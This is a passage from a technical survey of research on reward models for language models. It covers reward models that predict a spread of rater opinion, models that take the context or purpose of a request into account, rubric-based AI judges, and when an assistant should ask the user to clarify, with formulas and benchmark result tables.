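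*Diverging Preferences* instead counted the causes of disagreement between different people. The same person can score greetings almost at random and still reliably prefer short answers. A single disagreement can also combine a firm preference with a random choice, for example when one rater firmly prefers the shorter answer and the other has no preference and happens to pick the longer one.

Constructed preferences are neither clearly signal nor clearly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. The person who scored the Kanye West answer 87 and 54 may have applied a different reasonable criterion each time. Averaging or excluding the two scores would lose that information, but asking separately about balance and directness would capture it.

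The evidence shows that not every disagreement between raters reflects a difference in values, but it does not show that most disagreements are noise. To settle the question, researchers would need to have several people rate the same items, then have each person rate them again.

A basic version of this would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank ordinary raters by reliability. With 20 repeats, the estimate of how often a rater agrees with themselves has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Pooling the 500 repeats across all raters would reduce the standard error to roughly two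 points, as long as people do not just remember their first answers.

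## Experiments with reward models that predict a spread of opinion

Experiments in *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models, trained on ordinary ratings, do not show less confidence in their highest-scoring answer when a question divides people. If they did, developers might be able to identify such questions without paying for repeated ratings.

### Decisive scores on divided questions

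Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, and tested them on about 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Some learned from the majority vote on each pair and others from every rater's label. The gap between two rewards gives a Bradley-Terry probability for the answer the model favors, which averaged as follows:

| How raters judged the pair | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, every label |
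|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging preferences | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on every label lowered the models' confidence about equally on pairs where raters agreed and pairs where they were divided. The models could detect ties to some extent. Tied answers probably tend to resemble each other, which a reward model can detect, while answers that divide raters can differ as much in length or format as answers with a clear winner.

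The researchers also measured how well a small reward gap identifies strongly divided pairs, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The majority-vote models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, while the models trained on every label scored 0.438 and 0.489. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also did no better than guessing on MultiPref, scoring 0.494 and 0.400.

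### Adjusting the size of the gap

An earlier remedy kept the single score but tried to make the gap reflect how much people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model compare each pair of answers ten times, with some randomness in its replies, and treated the results as ten votes. If k of the votes go to answer A, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}$$

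This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

A pair with a large margin needs a wider reward gap to reach the same loss, so training pushes the two rewards further apart in unanimous pairs than in contested ones.

To test the method, three people estimated, for each of 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the other 44 it hardly changed. The gain and the test were both small, and the predictions were compared with three people's estimates rather than actual votes.

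The formula also does not account for which answer the ten votes favor. If the human rater chose A and all ten AI votes went to B, the margin is still 1, so training pushes harder towards A, even though the human label deserves extra scrutiny in this case.

### Predicting a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead changed the reward model to predict a range rather than a single reward. They called the method distributional preference learning and built two versions.

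The mean-and-variance version predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and assumes a normal distribution. If a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The fraction inside is the difference in average reward divided by the spread of that difference. A wide spread therefore pulls the predicted vote towards 50%.

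The categorical version makes no assumption about the shape. It chooses a fixed list of possible rewards and predicts a probability for each one. Writing $p_i(A)$ for the chance that A has the i-th lowest reward on the list, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i>j} p_i(A)\,p_j(B) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(A)\,p_i(B)$$

and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice.

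A model can learn a spread of opinion from single votes because divisive answers win and lose in a different pattern from middling ones. A middling answer reliably beats worse answers and loses to better ones, while a divisive answer wins some of its comparisons against both. In the researchers' earlier simulation with safe alternatives and gambles, the method correctly gave the gambles a wide spread. But careless ratings of an answer would produce a similar pattern.

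To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they calculated the explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+E[\sigma^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much the average reward varies from answer to answer, and E[σ²] is the average variance within a single answer's reward distribution. A value of 1 means the prompt and answer fully determine the reward, and lower values mean hidden context has more influence.

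### A test with two mixed criteria

They tested both versions on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in which the criterion is a known hidden context. The mean-and-variance version gave an explained variance of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions correctly gave their lowest value for the mixture. But the categorical version also gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so a developer can't conclude much from a single value without a comparison.

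They then tested whether the predicted spread could make a reward model safer. They used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe answer to each prompt with an unsafe one. Under cautious scoring, they ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted reward distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ in the mean-and-variance version.

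| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe answer | Chose the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
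| Categorical, cautious | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring with the categorical version reduced the preference for unsafe answers to 13.4%, from 25.1% with the standard model, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring, because when answers were ranked by average reward, both distributional models preferred unsafe answers more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward models, not an assistant trained on the cautious scores.

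Caution works here because a helpful but harmful answer has a wide spread of scores, and the low scores are a good reason to avoid it. In the college admissions example, caution would do harm. An answer about the Pell Grant would get a cautious score of −1, its value to students who don't need the grant, and would rank below an answer that doesn't mention the grant, which scores 0.

### Using every rater's graded label

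*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested an improved mean-and-variance model on ordinary disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss uses only which answer won. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and whether a preference was slight or significant, and they trained the model to match the full set of raters' labels on each pair.

They modelled the difference between two rewards as

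$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. Preferences for B use the same cut-offs with a minus sign. The correlation ρ reflects that a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. The researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

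Suppose two answers, A and B, have the same average reward and ρ is zero. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 76% ties and almost no significant preferences. If each has a standard deviation of 1, it predicts 28% ties and significant preferences for A and for B at 14% each. The earlier loss is the same in both cases, because the model predicts in each that A wins half the time.

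A classifier trained for HelpSteer2 predicts what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. If the classifier assigns a substantial probability to both 1 and 5, it flags the answer as divisive.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-and-variance, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
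| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The graded version detected divided pairs better than the Bradley-Terry model and was just as accurate at predicting raters' choices. The earlier loss had poor accuracy, which is puzzling because it did not reduce accuracy in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own test. The difference may come from the data or the details of training.

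These detectors are still weak. If the detection scores of divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.615 that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs will catch only about a third of the divided ones. A filter with an AUROC of 0.648 will catch 38% at the same error rate. Each test set had only about 70 strongly divided pairs, so an AUROC could easily be off by 0.04. The detectors are probably better than guessing, but the ranking of the distributional methods is less certain.

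The researchers used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests for testing assistants. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive and found 21 where some assistants had complied and others refused, and another 8 that were underspecified. Both are plausible sources of disagreement, but the researchers did not report the same counts for prompts the classifier rated as uncontroversial.

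### Why votes leave the spread uncertain

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every μ and every σ leaves all predicted votes unchanged. The doubling also doesn't change which of two answers gets the higher cautious score.

Comparing spreads across prompts is more of a problem. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the doubling can apply to one prompt and not another without changing any predicted vote. Votes alone therefore don't determine which prompts have the widest spreads, which a developer looking for divisive questions needs to know. The fixed cut-offs in *Diverging Preferences* remove this ambiguity, as long as raters mean the same thing by "slightly" and "significantly" on every prompt.

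Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two labels, called anchors, to individual answers. One records whether the answer meets a low standard of quality, τ₁, and the other whether it meets a higher standard, τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that it meets each, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. The spread and average are then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

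For example, the low standard could be 0 and the high standard 1. If 98% of raters think an answer meets the low standard and 2% think it meets the high one, its average is 0.5 and its spread is about 0.25. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is about 1.

The researchers had another reward model or a language model score each answer and converted the scores into anchors, rather than collecting such labels from people. For reward models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on HelpSteer3 data, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 79.4% with Bradley-Terry, 78.7% with the plain mean-and-variance model, and 79.9% to 83.8% with anchors. On PPE-P, a test of people's preferences, the figures were 60.9%, 60.3%, and 61.4% to 63.0%. After training on MultiPref, however, one anchored model beat Bradley-Terry by almost nine percentage points on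 RewardBench but was about one point worse on PPE-P.

The competing models did not receive the AI scores, so some of the gain may come from learning a stronger AI's opinion of each answer. The anchors also provide little information about human disagreement, because the formula needs the share of raters who think an answer meets each standard, whereas one AI score gives only a yes or no. The learned spread may therefore mostly reflect how hard the AI's score is to predict. Fang and colleagues show that anchors made the spread less dependent on the average, and that the rewards worked better for choosing answers and training an assistant. They do not report whether the spread was wider where raters disagreed.

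### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak, which suits raters who differ slightly but not two camps who love and hate the same answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more flexible model that scores answers from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word become the distribution of scores. The loss resembles that of the categorical version, except that equal scores count as a failure instead of half a win:

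$$L = -\ln \sum_{i>j} p_i(\text{chosen})\,p_j(\text{rejected})$$

A further training step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to push scores towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. These labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 points. Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

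These results concern the quality of answers. The researchers suggest that several peaks could represent disagreement between raters, but their training data recorded one winner per pair and they did not test the model on split votes. The loss can also produce several peaks when the raters don't form camps. If a pair's votes split evenly, the loss is lowest when the two answers never get the same score and each is equally likely to score higher. The model can achieve this by always giving answer A a 5 and giving answer B a 3 or a 7 with equal probability. These scores minimize the loss whether the raters form two camps or choose at random.

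In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared predicted distributions with repeated human ratings. They adapted diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to produce scores. A small network starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Running it 32 times with different noise gives 32 scores, which can cluster around any number of peaks.

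On HelpSteer2, the diffusion model's predicted helpfulness scores would have to move an average of 0.80 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, to match the raters' scores, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution of scores for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the same baseline on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on two others. Some error is unavoidable because three to five ratings give only a rough picture of what a larger group would think.

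The predicted helpfulness scores had several peaks for 37.6% of answers on which raters differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of those that got both high and low ratings. The model therefore responds to disagreement but also produces many false positives. Using the presence of several peaks as a yes-or-no test for polarised answers gives an AUROC of about 0.63. This is close to the results in *Diverging Preferences*, although that paper tested pairs of answers rather than single answers.

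Wang and colleagues also let the model skip the 30% of decisions on which it was least certain. Accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, and by 6.2 points in choosing correct answers to mathematics problems. The mathematics result suggests that the predicted spread includes the model's own uncertainty, since people's tastes do not affect whether a solution is correct. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average score improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

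### Several reward models that vote

Another way to represent a spread of opinion is to train several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for a set in which the weighted share of models that score one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. They train the first model on the raters' vote shares and each later model on the error that remains.

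The researchers tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In many cases, a set of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always votes for one answer. This comparison favors the sets, because such a single model can only predict 0% or 100%. The researchers did not include the probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model, which can predict values in between, such as 60%.

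The advantage of a set of reward models is that each one has consistent preferences and could be used to train a separate assistant, so users could choose an assistant that suits them. But the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of raters. Suppose half of the raters prefer the shorter answer to one prompt and half prefer the more technical answer to another. These could be the same people, or the two halves might not overlap at all. The vote shares would be the same either way, and Halpern and colleagues accept that no method can recover the true groups from them.

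### What a spread leaves out

Strong opposition among raters is especially hard to predict from the text alone. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in people's ratings, but finds that models often underestimate how much raters split into opposing camps. Even an accurate prediction would not separate stable disagreement from noise. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers need repeated votes from the same rater to do that.

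A perfectly predicted spread of ratings would also not show which answer suits which reader. Suppose half the raters of the potassium answers picture a doctor reading them and half picture a patient, and each rater gives 9 to the answer that suits that reader and 3 to the other. Each answer then gets half 9s and half 3s. The distributions would be the same if half the raters gave both answers a 9 and the other half gave both a 3, but then it would not matter which answer the assistant gave.

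Both answers have an average score of 6, so ranking by average ties them. Cautious scoring gives both a 3, so it ranks them below a vague answer that everyone scores 4. To give each reader the answer they would score 9, the reward model needs information about whether a doctor or a patient is asking.

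## Experiments that tell reward models the purpose and situation of a request

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the scoring of answers into two steps to help reward models use information about who is asking and why. The first step identifies the context, which a person may state or a model may infer from the prompt. The second judges the answers within that context.

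Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold in all circumstances. They argue that many comparisons of AI answers, perhaps most, are non-basic, because some further fact about the situation could reverse them. For example, the best answer to a question about etiquette may depend on where the user lives.

### Judging error and context error

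The two steps can go wrong separately, and Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on how much each contributes to the total error. Suppose a prompt could have come from several contexts z, and let p(z) be the true chance of each one. Write $\Delta_z$ for the true reward gap between answers A and B in context z, and mark the model's estimates with a hat. The overall gap is the average over contexts:

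$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z)\,\Delta_z, \qquad \hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z)\,\hat\Delta_z$$

Now add and subtract $\sum_z p(z)\hat\Delta_z$, the overall gap the model would give if it kept its own judgements but knew the true mix of contexts:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z)\big(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p(z)-\hat p(z)\big)$$

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

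$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \le \underbrace{\sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z|}_{\text{judging error}} + \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z)-\hat p(z)|}_{\text{context error}}$$

Suppose that 70% of the people who send a prompt are novices, who prefer A by 1, and 30% are experts, who prefer B by 2. The true gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so A is slightly preferred on average. A model that judges each group correctly but assumes a 50/50 mix estimates the gap as 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and ranks B higher. Its judging error is zero, and its context error is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the full difference between 0.1 and −0.5.

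Another model might use the true mix but predict that experts prefer B by 3. It also ranks B higher, with a gap of −0.2, but entirely because of judging error. Better information about who sends the prompt would fix the 50/50 model but not this one.

The two errors can also cancel. If a model estimates a 50/50 mix and an expert preference for B of only 0.8, it predicts a gap of exactly 0.1, although both estimates are wrong. Good accuracy on pooled votes is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would serve either group well.

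For a single user the formula is simpler. If c is the user's true context and ĉ is the model's guess, the error is at most

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

A wrong guess about the context does no harm if the model would score the answers the same way in both contexts. For example, mistaking a nurse for a doctor may not change which answer about potassium scores highest.

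The bound doesn't specify how detailed a context should be. With no context, every mistake counts as judging error. At the other extreme, if the context is "the preferred answer is A", judging is trivial but guessing the context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. They also take average utility as the correct target, although comparisons alone are not enough to determine it.

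If models judge well once they know the context, developers could pay raters to describe contexts instead of ranking answers to ambiguous prompts. Pitis and colleagues suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible answers, which would make describing contexts a more efficient use of raters' time. They did not try this with raters, and their experiments mostly test whether models can judge answers when given a context.

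### Pairs of answers that swap places

Most preference data don't suit that test, because one answer is better in nearly any context, so a model can succeed without reading the context. Pitis and colleagues therefore built a "reasonable preference reversal" dataset. Each item has one prompt, two answers and two contexts, and the better answer changes with the context. A model that ignores the context will be right half the time.

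In one item, a user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, manganese and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers sales and market reach. The dataset gives the context in two forms, a criterion and a scenario. The criterion is a short phrase. A is the better answer if the essay should use verified nutritional and historical facts, and B is better if it should consider the economic impact on the food industry. The scenario is a story about the user, a high school student who is either working on a project for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition.

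GPT-4 Turbo produced the whole dataset, starting from about 42,000 existing prompts. It proposed two criteria for a prompt, wrote an answer to suit each, and then reviewed the result under instructions to reject doubtful items. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the training pairs, together with some ordinary preference data, and compared it with models that had no such training:

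| Model | No context | With the criterion | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| 7-billion reward model before this training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| 7-billion reward model after this training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 items | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Scenarios were harder than criteria for every untrained model. The model has to infer from a scenario what a student in a nutrition class needs, while a criterion states it directly.

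The 98.5% overstates the trained model's ability, since the same GPT-4 Turbo procedure wrote its training and test items. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test, which other researchers built from system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant before the user writes anything. On this benchmark, the trained model scored 51.7% without the system prompt and 78.7% with it. It was still the best model tested, ahead of the untrained version at 67.9% and GPT-4 Turbo at 64.0%.

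All these items are synthetic. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the careful filtering made the right answer fairly easy to see once you know the context, and that the preferences may not match those of real users. The items are also mostly in English and limited to a single exchange.

### Ignored instructions and leaked answers

Models did much worse when the context contradicted ordinary ideas of quality. Pitis and colleagues took pairs from existing datasets and added an instruction to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed the instruction would reverse its usual preferences. On conversations from Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena), GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with the human choice 72% of the time. Full reversal would have lowered agreement to 28%, but it fell only to 39%. Agreement fell from 77% to 72% for UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and from 77% to 52% for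 the specially trained model. On another dataset, a small Llama 3 model's agreement barely changed, from 88% to 87%.

The failure suggests that part of each score comes from a fixed notion of quality that the context does not override. This may matter little when the request is for bad answers, which no sensible user wants, but it would also hurt a user whose reasonable request goes against the usual preference, such as someone who wants a blunt two-line reply.

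Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem with medical criteria. They took 1,000 health conversations, each with an AI answer and a criterion written by clinicians, and had a language model reverse the criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its pass-or-fail verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The judge is small and dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current large models.

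Adding context helped less with ordinary preference data than with the reversal data. Chatbot Arena's data didn't record users' purposes, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a plausible context after reading the prompt and both answers. With that context, the trained model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had preferred, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%.

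The 90.9% accuracy is better treated as a rough ceiling than as a gain a developer could expect in use, because GPT-4 could include features of the preferred answer in the context. The gap between 78.1% and 90.9% suggests that guessing the context is now the harder of the two steps, though an unknown part of the gap comes from this leakage. The researchers also wrote one context for each category of RewardBench, as any developer who knows a product's purpose could do. This raised the trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1%.

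### Newer reward models and stated principles

Since 2024 several groups have trained or tested reward models that read a written principle along with the prompt. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, and set aside 50 for testing. Ten language models answered each test prompt while trying to follow a principle, and four strong models ranked the answers by how well they followed it. The researchers kept a ranking only if two people considered it valid. The test has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to about 31,800 pairs of answers.

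GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of the pairs correctly. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model reached 81.9%, up from 71.3% before training. Three older reward models that output a single score ordered between 63.0% and 71.4% correctly. GPT-4.1 may have benefited from being one of the four models that set the correct rankings, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was another and reached only 72.8%.

A version of the 8-billion model that never saw the principles, in training or testing, still scored 67.4%. Some answers in this test are evidently better under almost any principle, unlike in the reversal data, so only about 15 of the 81.9 points come from the principle. The training method also mattered. The successful version learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for rankings close to the correct ones. Training the same model to imitate the correct evaluations instead lowered its score to 62.3%,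 below its starting point.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the context in the user's prompt itself. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and then rewrote the prompt four times, so that a different answer suited each version. In one task, the user asks what armed robbery is. A terse, formal answer suits a user who wants a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a user preparing a community safety workshop for teenagers.

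Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best was right on 70% of pairs, and the highest rate of choosing the fitting answer from all four was 49%. A model that ranked the four answers the same way every time would score 50% and 25%. The tested models respond to the purpose in a prompt, but an assistant trained on their scores would often learn the wrong style. The labels depend heavily on language models' judgments of which answer fits, since people inspected only a 20% sample.

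Human labels exist for narrower principles. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a test of 487 pairs in which people judged points such as whether an answer repeats itself or leaves out key information. The test keeps only labels on which all three raters agreed, so it excludes cases where people read the same principle differently.

### Too much context

Real contexts often contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the current request. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models and AI judges about 200 statements of a simulated user's values, taken from an international survey, and four statements about the user's preferred style. The best model chose the answer that suited the user about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

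The 99% figure is largely a result of filtering, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from the relevant statements. The drop of about 25 points with the full list is still informative, because that list also contained the information the models needed. Without instructions on which to prioritize, all six models followed the preferred style more often than the user's values when the two favored different answers.

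### Finding the criteria and applying them

Developers increasingly give AI judges a rubric, a checklist of requirements for a good answer to a particular prompt. Many requirements are implicit. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. The judge has to infer these requirements and then check the answers against them. These are roughly the two steps of the earlier bound.

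Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured the steps separately on 1,147 pairs of answers. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no requirements for each prompt. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
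| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The experts wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, so these gains do not come from the kind of leak that affected the Chatbot Arena contexts. Judges chose wrongly on about 40% to 45% of pairs when they used their own rubrics, and still did on 15% to 18% when they used the experts' rubrics. Most of the avoidable error therefore came from choosing the wrong requirements.

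Extra computation did not help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 self-written rubrics instead of four. By contrast, increasing the number of expert requirements from two to eight raised the accuracy of another judge, Gemini-3-Flash, from 75.4% to 85.3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the model-written rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the experts' requirements, and more than half of the items in each rubric matched none of them.

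The researchers chose hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would be higher. The rubrics also represent a consensus, because two experts drafted each one and a senior reviewer removed items that were subjective or that the two did not share. The test therefore measures whether a judge can find requirements that experts agree on, not whether it can recognise that a prompt has two reasonable rubrics, one for each kind of reader.

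### When the criteria conflict

Even a complete rubric may not determine which answer is better. If it includes both completeness and brevity without ranking them, it doesn't determine whether an answer that lists every travel option is better than a brief one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle such cases. They generated simple tasks, such as adding or comparing numbers, for which a program could check five criteria exactly. They then showed judges pairs of answers in which each answer was better on at least one criterion.

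When the instructions did not say how to weigh the criteria, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations. In 119 of those, it did not state the priority it had used. The researchers then gave it an explicit rule to choose an answer only if that answer was better on some criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to call the case undetermined. With this rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked no winners in the 400 conflicts and got all 400 control cases right. The required output format also changed, so the rule may not explain all of this large drop in winners picked.

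The same rule was less effective on ordinary AI answers. Pan and colleagues found 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, for example because one answer was more helpful and the other more truthful. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. It followed the rule in all 16, but its own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, unlike the raters', did not conflict.

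People also differ over such scores. Pan and colleagues applied the rule to 2,707 MultiPref comparisons in which a rater had preferred one answer overall. The rule contradicted that preference in 0.6% of cases when it used the rater's own scores on the three criteria, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three raters.

Much of the disagreement in these comparisons is therefore about which answer is more helpful or more truthful, rather than how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness. Telling a reward model to judge helpfulness would not resolve that part of the disagreement. The 0.6% figure may be too low, though, because raters could have chosen their scores on each criterion to match a verdict they had already reached.

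Specifying a trade-off between criteria lets the rule decide only a few more comparisons. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria, the rule decided 78.0% of comparisons without any weights. This rose to 80.5% when each criterion could have a weight between 20% and 40% and the rule picked a winner only if every such weighting agreed. The rule's choice contradicted the person's overall preference in 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those decided without weights.

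*Multi-Crit* (2025) extends this kind of test to questions about images. It has a human label for each criterion, so it can show whether a judge changes its choice when the criterion changes.

### Asking the user

Some prompts, such as a bare question about potassium, give no clue to the context. The assistant can then write an answer that covers every likely reader, guess the context, or ask the user for it.

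Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard formula from decision theory for what a question is worth. Let U(y) be the user's utility from answer y. The value of a question is

$$V = E_{\text{reply}}\Big[\max_y E[U(y)\mid\text{reply}]\Big] - \max_y E[U(y)]$$

This is the expected utility of the best answer after hearing the reply, minus that of the best answer available now.

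If B has zero utility in the example of novices and experts, A has a utility of 1 for a novice and −2 for an expert. An assistant that doesn't ask which the user is does best by choosing A, for an average utility of 0.1. An assistant that asks can give A to novices and B to experts, for an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Asking raises average utility by 0.6, so the assistant should ask if the trouble to the user reduces utility by less than that.

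If experts also preferred A, but only by 0.2, the question would have no value, because the reply could not change the choice. Raters can therefore persistently disagree about how much better an answer is without giving the assistant a reason to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) also adopts the principle that an assistant should ask only when the reply will change the result. Whether a question is needed also varies between people, because a request may be ambiguous to one user and clear to another (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026).

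Language models ask for clarification too rarely. *When to Ask, When to Answer* cites earlier evidence that, when a question is ambiguous, they ask less often than people do and instead answer one interpretation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise ambiguity when asked about it directly, but seldom mention it otherwise. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

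Reward models may be part of the cause, since an assistant will learn to ask clarifying questions only if asking earns a high score. In one *RubricBench* example, a user asks for the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate, and a model-written rubric favors the answer that assumes 3% over the one that asks for the rate.

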